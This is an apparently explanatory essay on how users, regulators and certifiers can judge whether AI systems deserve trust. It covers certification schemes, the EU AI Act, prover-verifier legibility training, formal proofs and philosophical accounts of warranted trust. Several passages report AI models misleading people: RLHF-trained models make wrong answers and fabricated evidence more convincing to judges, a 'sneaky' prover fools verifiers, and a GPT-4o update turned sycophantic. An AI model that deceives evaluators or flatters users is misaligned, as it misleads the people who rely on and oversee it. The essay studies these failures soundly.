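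Another objection is that such decisions belong to the law, which has democratic authority and can force companies to comply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see certification as a complement to the law, with laws setting the minimum, technical standards specifying what it requires, and certifiers checking compliance while legislators catch up with new systems. They point to Connecticut, whose governor signed a law in June 2026 creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety goals.

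They worry most that buyers may not care, since many choose by price, convenience or brand. They therefore propose targeting procurement departments, insurers and investors. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data, spread because business customers began to demand it from their suppliers, though no law required it. Since few shoppers looked at the ratings behind a badge, professional buyers are probably a better target than the public.

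Another problem is that one grade has to serve people with different standards. Under LEED, a building can make up for poor marks on water with good marks on energy. If an AI system could do the same, a patient who cared most about privacy could not tell from a gold certificate whether the system protected it. Separate grades for each quality would help. Pfeuffer (2025) tested graded labels, like the Nutri-Score on European food, on two imaginary products, a smart fridge and a voice assistant. Grades also suit people who need different levels of the same quality, such as novices and experts, whereas a simple pass can match only one level.

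Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that the industry may capture its certifiers, and they ask for public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts of interest and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdicts. Those checks would help to expose lenient certifiers. But they do not specify who would pay the certifiers, and if developers did, certifiers would still have an incentive to be lenient.

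### The EU's conformity assessment

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and, as the Saarland Informatics Campus explains, requires "conformity assessments" for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that select job applicants, decide on access to education or score people's credit. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system.

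Under the text adopted in 2024, most providers assess their own systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit scoring, although the word "assessment" suggests an outside inspector. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must use an authorised outside organisation, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the official technical standards. For AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, the body that approves the product also checks the AI requirements. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

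A CE mark on a real counterpart of MyJob would therefore record the developer's own judgement that the system meets the Act's standards, whereas people in de Almeida's experiments believed a panel of experts had awarded the label. The mark also could not help an employer choose between two hiring systems, because every such system legally on sale would have to carry it. If the rule works, its benefit is keeping the worst systems off the market.

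How well a provider's signed declaration indicates that a system is trustworthy depends on enforcement. A careless provider can sign as easily as a careful one, so the signature alone doesn't distinguish them. Fines can discourage false declarations, but the expected penalty is proportional to the chance of getting caught. If the fine is €15 million and regulators detect one false declaration in 50, the expected penalty is €300,000. A provider who stands to earn more than that from an unreliable system still has a reason to sign.

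## Does building a trustworthy system also make it easy to assess?

Audits and labels come after a system is built, but how easy it is to assess depends largely on its developers' earlier decisions about what to train it for, what it will record and what they will publish.

Developers can aim to build a system that deserves trust, one that wins trust, or one that is assessable, meaning that a particular person can accurately judge its trustworthiness from evidence they can obtain and understand. A system can meet any one of these aims without meeting the others, as eight imaginary examples show.

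| System | Deserves trust | Wins trust | Assessable by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journey planner with accurate arrival times, which commuters compare with the clock every day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sound earthquake alarm from a respected institute, in a region that has had no large earthquake since | Yes | Yes | No |
| A good timetabling program with an ugly interface, whose results any school could check for clashes | Yes | No | Yes |
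| An accurate diagnostic program from an unknown company that keeps its test results secret | Yes | No | No |
| A fluent chatbot that invents references, which users could look up but don't | No | Yes | Yes |
| A friendly career adviser whose bad advice takes years to show | No | Yes | No |
| A translation program that produces obvious gibberish | No | No | Yes |
| A share-picking program with no trading record, from an unknown firm, that will lose money | No | No | No |

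People trust both the chatbot and the career adviser more than they should, but the two systems need different remedies. A better interface might get the chatbot's users to open a few references, but no interface can show people how their careers will turn out. Nobody can see how accurate the diagnostic program already is, so its makers would gain little by making it more accurate.

Liao and Sundar want designers and regulators to separate a model's trustworthiness from the way a system communicates it. In their view, transparency helps people judge a model but is not in itself a reason to trust it. For example, a company's documentation can clearly show that its model is bad.

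### Must a trustworthy system be verifiable?

Standards bodies and psychologists define trustworthiness differently. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology published in 2022, defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Schlicker and colleagues treat it as a property that may stay hidden. If a secretive company's diagnostic program cannot be verified, it is untrustworthy by the ISO definition, however accurate it is, but the psychological model considers it trustworthy for anyone whose standards it meets.

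The ISO definition suits buyers and regulators, who have to act on evidence. It makes producing that evidence part of the developer's job and prevents a vendor from appealing to merits that nobody can check. But it also means, oddly, that the company could make its program trustworthy just by publishing old test results. The wording also leaves open who must be able to verify the system. METR's staff could check claims inside Anthropic that the public cannot, so a system might be verifiable for METR but not for the public.

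Schlicker and colleagues' psychological definition allows for a mistake that the ISO definition rules out. Suppose a hospital rejects the diagnostic program because it has seen no test results. By the ISO definition, the hospital is right that the program is untrustworthy. By the psychological definition, its judgment is justified but inaccurate, and its patients miss out on better diagnoses. Measuring the harm secrecy does requires a definition that allows for this loss. Under either definition, the hospital should probably reject the program, since it can't know that the program is good.

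In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) treat trustworthiness as the properties of a system that justify relying on it. They accept that a trustworthy system may not be trusted if people can't see how it behaves. But they count traceability and auditability among the properties that make a system trustworthy, so in their view making a system easier to check also makes it more trustworthy.

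Some of this disagreement disappears once trustors set their own standards. If a regulator requires being able to check a system, one that the regulator cannot check fails in the psychological model too. A patient who only wants the right diagnosis may not require this. Definitions cannot settle the practical question for developers, which is whether the training that makes a system more accurate also makes it easier to check.

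### Training a model to be easy to check

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well, so that it produces more like them. If the score depends only on the final answer, the model isn't rewarded for showing clear working. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on grade-school maths problems. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its working eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, where the team worked, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging the highly optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones.

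The researchers then trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. If v(x, z) is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for solution z to problem x, the ideal has two parts:

- Completeness: for every problem x, the prover's solution is correct and scores 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x, any wrong solution from a prover of the same kind scores 0.

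Neural networks can only approximate this. In each round of training, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The prover then learns to write solutions that convince the verifier. Its instructions assign it either a helpful role, in which the solutions should be correct, or a sneaky role, in which they should be wrong. In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of attempts at the same problem.

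| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with V′ above zero | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, with V′ above zero | −V′ | V′ |
| Any solution with V′ at or below zero | −1 | −1 |

The more convincing a wrong solution is, the larger the helpful prover's penalty. In the next round, the verifier also trains on the latest prover's solutions, including the sneaky ones.

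Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People with 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although the training had not used their judgments. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often, but they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

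Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error does. In an ideal case, users of the legible 60% model notice every error and redo 40 problems out of 100, while users of the 80% model notice none and are left with 20 errors. The legible model is then better if a missed error is more than twice as bad as redoing a problem. Real users would miss some errors in legible solutions and catch some in the others, so the legible model's advantage would be smaller.

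The method also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked with verifiers that had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of that power, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. They also needed maths problems with known answers, which are much easier to find than, say, legal questions with known answers.

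Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get answers right, and a translator rewrites its solutions so that a small verifier can check them, while keeping the same answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained by a method similar to Kirchner's. This shows that rewriting a solution need not make it less accurate. However, all of these models are old and small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so people may still miss the errors.

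A translator that has to keep the solver's answer could argue for a wrong one, like the models that wrote one-sided arguments in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Kim and Lee therefore reverse the reward when the solver is wrong, so that a more convincing translation scores lower. The translation also does not have to show how the solver reached its answer. This hardly matters in maths, where a reader can check each step, but it would matter to someone checking whether a system was honest. Kim and Lee suggest that having a single model reason first and then write its proof might also reduce the loss, though they did not test this.

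### Training a model to win approval

Companies often refine chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. The training therefore rewards answers that raters approve of, and their approval matches correctness only as far as they can recognise a correct answer.

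Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The table shows how often these judges accepted wrong outputs.

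| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

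*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later examination of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on these figures. They found that the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them, and that the model that assigned the rewards did not see the passage at all. When they reran the training, the model learned to choose the same option almost every time. They then repeated one question-answering setup with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study and looked only briefly at the programming task. They say that Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as a realistic part of the design.

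Wen's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. They support only the narrower conclusion that training for approval is risky when the model can't find the right answer and the judge can't recognise it. Even then, the outcome depends on other details. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

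Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that products trained on users' reactions have already misled people. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

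*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data tilts the reward and changes a model's behaviour. A standard formula shows how a slight bias can grow. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best the model can then do is to give answer y with probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

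where π₀(y) is the answer's original probability and r(y) its reward. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good blunt one 60% of the time. A typical reward model turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 1.5¹⁰, which is about 58. A model that used to give each answer half the time would now flatter the user 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

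Sycophancy also makes a model harder to assess because it undermines one of the few tests any user can run, asking the model whether it is sure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that correction and deference look the same from outside. If a model backs down on 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, backing down is good evidence of an error, but if it backs down on 80% of both, the user learns nothing by asking. The paper suggests training models to hold their position when they are highly confident, which would make them more reliable and easier to test.

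### Claims that others can check

Requiring a system to produce evidence for its claims can make it more accurate and easier to assess. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. It links its factual statements to the exact pages and highlights the relevant passages. If the library doesn't support an answer, the assistant is supposed to decline, explain why and suggest another way to ask. These requirements discourage unsupported claims and give users a quick way to check the rest.

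More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in a five-month trial of AVA. Karnatak and colleagues report that page references and the World Bank's reputation helped users decide how far to trust it. They also associate regular use with saving 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, but this relies on users' own estimates, and METR's trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. Neither result measures how many errors users caught. The World Bank's name may also increase trust in an answer that misreads a report. Karnatak and colleagues point to earlier research, which found that many of the sources language models cite only partly support the models' claims. A system restricted to one library also can't use good evidence from elsewhere.

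People who supervise coding agents have far more code than they can read. Aleti and colleagues propose that reviewers look at selected evidence instead, such as which requirement each piece of code serves, what the agent assumed and where it is uncertain. Agents would also monitor the code after release, so that review continues while people use it.

Aleti and colleagues have not tested this proposal, and how well it works depends largely on who selects the evidence. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement may sincerely report that its code meets it. Reviewers would be safer if they also had evidence from a source other than the agent, such as tests another person wrote, and read a random sample of the code. Otherwise they may miss defects, as did the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, who missed most of those that an automatic check had passed.

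Developers can also make claims about their own conduct easier to check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and several dozen co-authors argued that developers should replace general promises with specific claims that outsiders can test against evidence. Their recommendations included independent audits, payments to people who find flaws, shared records of incidents, and audit trails, which are logs of how developers built a system and how it behaves.

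A log is weak evidence if its owner can rewrite it after something goes wrong. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. A company can publish the hash of its test plan in March and the plan itself in June, and anyone can then confirm that the company did not remove the tests its system failed. A hash can't show that a log entry was true when somebody wrote it, but spot checks can help. If 5% of 1,000 entries are false, an auditor who investigates 50 at random has a better than 90% chance of finding at least one false entry.

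Researchers have since adapted another cryptographic technique, the zero-knowledge proof, to AI models. It can show that a particular model achieved a certain test score without revealing the model. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the test, and the proof can't show whether the test was any good.

### Proofs for every input

A formal proof can make software reliable and checkable at the same time. The developer states a property mathematically and proves that the program's behavior satisfies it for every input in a specified set. A valid proof rules out every violation of that property for those inputs, including any that an attacker chooses, whereas a program that passes 1,000 random tests could still have a failure rate of 0.3%.

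A proof's author does not need to be trustworthy. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that if a language model invents nonsense, a proof checker will reject the invalid proof and the model will have to try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it. It is much closer to perfect soundness than Kirchner's verifiers, which were neural networks that a prover could learn to fool.

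Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

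EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, where existing test programs feed data into the libraries. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all.

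These proofs are about conventional software and don't show that Claude, which wrote them, is honest or reliable in other work. The property Claude proved also doesn't cover everything users want. An image library could meet the no-crash guarantee and still show every photograph in the wrong colours. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they may not hold for a library on another kind of processor, and they may not hold for entry points they don't cover.

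A property can also fail to capture what its author meant. Suppose a developer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that property, so the property must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Someone who relies on a proof no longer has to check the code but still has to check the property. The property is usually much shorter than the code, but reading it takes training.

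For many uses of AI, nobody knows how to write that statement. There is no accepted mathematical definition of good career advice, and Smith and colleagues found it hard even to decide which behaviour counted as deception. A proof may not win users' trust either, since participants in Tausch and colleagues' study trusted a formally proven financial adviser no more than one without any assurance.

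### The costs of openness

Most evidence that helps people decide whether to trust a system is also useful to somebody else. A detailed account of how a company selected its training data would help a hospital judge a diagnostic program, but it would also help a competitor copy the program. When a company keeps such details secret, it is therefore hard to tell whether it is hiding a bad result or protecting a good method.

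Protecting patients' privacy can also make a medical chatbot harder to assess. Logs of its conversations are excellent evidence of its mistakes, but they describe patients' illnesses. Deleting names may not be enough to hide who the patients are, and deleting more can make the logs useless as evidence. For example, an auditor can't tell whether the chatbot recommended the right dose without knowing the patient's age and other medicines.

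Attackers can read published documentation as easily as customers can. A list of prompts that get past a safety filter shows customers where the filter is weak, but it also gives attackers working prompts until the developer fixes the filter. Details of how a company monitors its agents help both evaluators and anyone trying to avoid the monitoring. A proof that no input can crash a program is unusual because publishing it gives attackers little to use.

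Anthropic limits these costs by showing sensitive material only to selected evaluators such as METR, but everyone else then has to judge the evaluators.

### Cues that stop working

Once developers know which cues people rely on, they can improve the cues without improving the system. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it their target. Schlicker and colleagues proposed expiry dates for cues because the world around a system changes, but a cue can also become unreliable because developers have trained the system to produce it.

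Suppose an assistant adds a page reference only when it finds a passage that seems to support its claim. References accompany 80% of its correct claims and 20% of its wrong ones, so seeing one multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by four. Users like references, so the developer starts rewarding the assistant for including them. Soon the assistant adds them to 95% of its correct claims and 95% of its wrong ones, and seeing one no longer changes the odds.

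The developer could instead reward only references that a separate checker finds to support the claim. The assistant might then learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses, so the checker would need training against attempts to fool it, as in Kirchner's experiment. Verifiers in that experiment with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the initial round, for as long as the attacks continued. Some attacks still succeeded until the fourth round against verifiers with a tenth as much computing power as those. Better checkers make faking harder, though still possible, and Liao and Sundar look for cues that are hard to fake.

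A cue can also fail because researchers developed it on the wrong examples. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect (AUROC 0.993) at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. A version of the same method did little better than chance on incorrect programs from Wen and colleagues' own model.

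Evaluators can protect some cues by keeping them out of training, for instance by holding back test questions or testing on cases that arose after the developer finished the model. But if the questions stay secret, customers can't inspect them either, and have to trust the evaluator that the test covers what they need.

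## How much evidence does trust need?

Nobody can check everything about an AI system, so people have to decide whether the evidence they have is good enough to trust it. The decision depends on how well the evidence reflects the system's quality and on how much harm a mistake would do.

Clara, an imaginary doctor in an emergency department, uses a program that finds fractures in X-ray images. She requires it to be right at least 90% of the time, and it is right 95% of the time. But she trusts it because its screens look expensive, which is a bad reason for an accurate belief. Philosophers and computer scientists give different accounts of what her trust lacks.

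### Trust that depends on the system's quality

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) starts from the idea of a contract, which is any commitment, stated or implied, about what a system will do, such as giving correct answers or treating people of different races alike. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Someone's trust in the system is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes that trust.

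One can test whether trust is warranted by imagining a change in the system's capability and asking whether the person's trust would change too. Suppose an update cuts the fracture program's accuracy from 95% to 75% but leaves its screens unchanged. Clara would trust it as much as before, so her trust was unwarranted even when the program was trustworthy. Jacovi and Miller use the example of a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good models and good interfaces, so a good interface can be what the lens model calls a cue with some validity. But the interface does not make the model accurate, and trust based on it will persist if the model gets worse.

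Jacovi and Miller describe two routes to warranted trust. They call trust intrinsic if it comes from seeing how the system reasons. For example, Clara might learn that the program examines the edges of the bone and ignores the hospital's stamp in the corner of the image. For this to work, the explanation has to reflect the program's real reasoning, she has to understand it, and it has to match her idea of good reasoning. A layperson who reads a short, clear decision rule for a rare disease may gain no intrinsic trust, because they don't know what a good rule looks like. A feeling of insight can also be mistaken, as it often was in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

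Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, much as a patient may trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, results from real use or a test. Real use provides the most realistic cases, but nobody controls which ones come up. A test can target one contract, such as equal accuracy for different groups. In each case, the user is trusting the evaluation, so a bad system must not be able to pass it. The test cases have to resemble the ones the user will meet, the answer key has to be right, and the score has to measure the property named in the contract.

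Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, note that trust can respond to a system's quality and still be far too high. Suppose Clara would estimate the program's accuracy at 99% if it were actually 90%, and at 95% if it were actually 75%. Her trust would then depend on the program's quality, but she would still use it at 75% accuracy, well below her own standard. Ferrario and Loi therefore want trust to be justified as well as warranted.

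### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argues in *How to trust intelligently* that sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who do not, so she rejects the common aim of having more trust in society. Trust is well placed if the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand.

O'Neill was writing about people and institutions, but her argument also applies to campaigns for public trust in AI. A hospital that encourages its staff to use all its AI programs, good and bad, will increase their trust in the bad ones as well as the good. If it published test results that led staff to abandon the bad programs, total trust might fall, but a larger share of it would go to the good ones.

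To place trust well, people also need evidence they can use. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, quotes O'Neill as saying that they must be able to "grasp relevant evidence and distinguish cases". A long technical report may contain everything an engineer needs to judge the fracture program, but it does not help Clara if she cannot follow it. A one-page table of the program's accuracy on wrists, hips and children's elbows might help her.

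Clara's trust is well placed by O'Neill's definition as far as competence and reliability go, because the program finds fractures reliably. But she did not place it intelligently, since she would have trusted a bad program that had the same screens. Honesty is harder to apply to a program, so it may make more sense to ask whether the company reporting the test results is honest. If Clara depends on a certifier, she needs evidence that the certifier, rather than the program, is competent, honest and reliable.

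### Reliable methods and opaque systems

Even the developers of the fracture program may be unable to follow how it gets from millions of pixels to a diagnosis. Reliabilists hold that this need not matter, because a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree outside without knowing how eyes work.

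In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies this to algorithms and calls it "computational reliabilism". He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. He compares algorithms to microscopes, which scientists consider reliable because of the optics used to build and calibrate them, the skill of their users and the scrutiny of other scientists. He judges an algorithm's reliability by three kinds of indicators, which are technical performance, a sound basis in the relevant science, and acceptance by a community that has debated and replicated the results.

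Durán uses an experiment to argue that performance alone is not enough to justify trust. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish people who were wanted or convicted from everybody else. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, it did no better than chance, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that anyone would be justified in believing someone is a criminal because of their facial features. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the researchers had no scientific account connecting these to facial features such as the distance between the eyes.

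Durán defines reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, so a high score on one set of photographs does not establish it. It is hard to know how far the pattern holds beyond those photographs without a scientific reason for it.

Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, asks when confidence in a whole system is justified, as opposed to belief in one output. Suppose a company installs many copies of the fracture program. After a year of new scanners and different patients, each copy has a probability r = 0.9 of still meeting its hospital's standard. If c is Clara's confidence that her copy meets it, her confidence is exactly right when c = r. (This 0.9 is the chance that the program is good enough, which is different from its accuracy on X-rays.) A method of assessment is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion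 of confidence levels that satisfy

|c − r| ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin, such as 0.05. Clara's confidence is justified if a reliable method of assessment produced it.

Judging programs by their screens makes people too confident in bad programs that look attractive and not confident enough in good ones that look ugly. Clara's confidence is therefore unjustified, even if it happens to be exactly 0.9. It could have been justified if she had relied on competent tests in her own hospital, although she would know no more about how the program works internally.

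Under Durán's definition, taken literally, Clara is justified in believing that a patient's wrist is broken when the program reports it, because a reliable algorithm produced the report. This holds even though she has a bad reason for trusting the program. That seems too generous, since she would believe a worthless program just as readily.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) propose to remedy this by counting the person as part of the process. Suppose the screen of a rescue robot reads "door, 100%". A developer who knows the robot's weaknesses will stay cautious, but a new user may conclude that there is certainly a door. The same software is then part of a reliable process for the developer and an unreliable one for the new user. Schmidt and Blatt add that people who want to act responsibly must be able to give reasons for considering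 the process reliable. Clara has no good reasons to give. Schmidt and Blatt think most users will have to get theirs from certifiers.

These philosophers use "justified" differently from Schlicker and colleagues, who count a judgement as justified if the person reasoned carefully, even from a misleading manual. For Ferrario, justification also depends on how often judgements based on such manuals turn out to be right.

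Reliabilism is hard to apply. Ferrario acknowledges that the true probability r is generally unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from records such as past malfunctions and measurements. They also have to decide which cases to count when measuring reliability, a problem the philosopher Stefan Buijsman has examined for machine learning. Suppose the fracture program is right 95% of the time overall but 70% of the time on children's elbows. When Clara reads its report on a child's elbow, her belief looks well supported by the overall figure but not by the narrower one. The narrower figure is more relevant, but if she keeps narrowing the category, for example to seven-year-old girls with an old injury, she will soon run out of test cases.

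### Does checking replace trust?

If people need trust only where they cannot check, evidence might seem to replace trust rather than support it. Someone who has multiplied two numbers by hand does not need to trust a calculator's answer. Jacovi and Miller agree that trust requires risk, so no trust remains when a check removes all the risk.

But the evidence usually comes from past cases, not the one at hand. Clara's hospital can check last year's diagnoses, but she has to act on tonight's. Onder, Rudra and colleagues observe in *Trust Over Time* that medical AI may have passed strong tests in advance, but that its reliability for an individual patient usually can't be fully assessed until afterwards. In the meantime, doctors have to vouch for it. Past results can make it reasonable to rely on a program, but it may still be wrong this time.

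Ferrario and Loi build on this by treating trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. They describe four doctors:

| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has good grounds to believe the program trustworthy | A trained doctor who knows its error patterns | A careful doctor who thinks it works well under supervision |
| Lacks such grounds | An enthusiast impressed by colleagues' praise or an easy interface | A sceptical newcomer who has never used it |

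Clara is like the enthusiast. With evidence, she would have a good reason to check less, as the trained doctor does. That reason must also be why she checks less. A doctor who believes in the program but skips the checks only because she has no time does not have the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi recommend.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations increase doctors' well-founded trust in the AI, because a doctor uses an explanation mostly to examine a suspicious output, which is a form of monitoring. Explanations may instead increase patients' trust in the doctor and the AI together, since patients have reason to want a doctor who does not trust the AI completely.

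Ferrario and Loi also recall O'Neill's warning, in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that ever tighter institutional controls meant to rebuild public trust could endanger it. Her warning is a reason for caution about supervising doctors, who may find constant supervision insulting, but hardly a reason to leave a program unmonitored. Where a complete check takes little effort, people should do it, and they lose nothing if they no longer need trust.

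### Can people trust machines at all?

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) summarises their argument. We rely on microwave ovens and tides as well as on people, but trust is usually taken to be reliance plus something extra. The philosopher Annette Baier identified this as dependence on another's goodwill, while others propose moral commitments or obligations. These philosophers argue that AI systems have none of these, so what people call trust in AI is only reliance.

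In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that trust has a specific function that is absent between people and AI. On his view, using a navigation app every day without understanding it does not amount to trusting it. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues criticise efforts by governments and companies to close a supposed "public trust deficit" in medical AI. They consider trust the wrong basis for the public's relationship with the technology.

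Ferrario replies that the concept of trust need not carry over unchanged from human relationships, where philosophers still disagree about it. A confidence trickster relies on his victims' goodwill without trusting them, so trust must involve more than relying on someone's goodwill. Trust also doesn't require a rational assessment of the other person's abilities, since a child trusts a parent without making one. Ferrario proposes to treat trust as a property of reliance, roughly how little monitoring it involves or how confident the user is. On this view, all reliance involves some degree of trust.

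Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter for either side, because people say they trust their scales and rely on their cardiologists. The choice of word makes little difference to how much evidence people need. If Clara overestimates the program's accuracy, her patients suffer the same mistakes whether she trusts it or merely relies on it.

The choice may still affect whom people hold responsible. Someone who feels betrayed by a program may blame the program, which cannot apologise or pay compensation, instead of the company that sold it. Those who would restrict trust to people are right to raise this problem, but their opponents can address it by stating which contract a system should keep and who is responsible if the system fails.

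### How the stakes set the threshold

Suppose a correct output brings a gain G and a wrong one a loss L, and doing without the system brings neither. If the system is right with probability p, the average result of relying on it is

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if

p > L/(G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%. A user who believes a system is right 95% of the time expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 per use. If it is actually right 85% of the time, the user loses 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 = 0.5 per use on average, or 50 over 100 uses.

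A mistaken belief about a system's accuracy does harm only when the believed and true figures fall on opposite sides of the 90% threshold. Someone who believes a system is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 92% is badly overconfident but still right to use it. Underestimates can also do harm. A user who rejects a 95% system, believing it is right 85% of the time, loses a gain of 0.5 per use. Clara's bad reason does no harm as long as the program stays above 90%. If an update takes it below 90%, her reason will do harm, because nothing on the screens will show the drop.

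Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required reliability rises with the moral stakes. They use a well-known example in which somebody drives past a bank on a Friday, sees a long queue and remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. Memory seems good enough if a late deposit would mean a small fine, but the person should check the opening hours if it would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes change what the person knows or only what it is sensible to do. The formula above requires only that they change what it is sensible to do. Schmidt and Blatt add that higher stakes call for more thorough reasons, so a doctor choosing a cancer test owes a better explanation than somebody choosing a music app.

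The threshold can differ between two outputs of the same system. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot that maps radiation for police officers and other emergency workers. If entering a safe room brings a gain of 1 and entering a contaminated one a loss of 99, an officer should go in only when the room is more than 99% likely to be safe. An alarm that is right just 5% of the time is therefore enough to justify staying out, but an all-clear that is right 98% of the time is not enough to justify going in. The officer also has to know that the map can detect radiation from solid objects but may miss other sources, such as those in a contaminated laboratory.

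Higher thresholds require much more testing. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 30 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system's success rate is above a threshold of 0.9, and about 3,000 for a threshold of 0.999.

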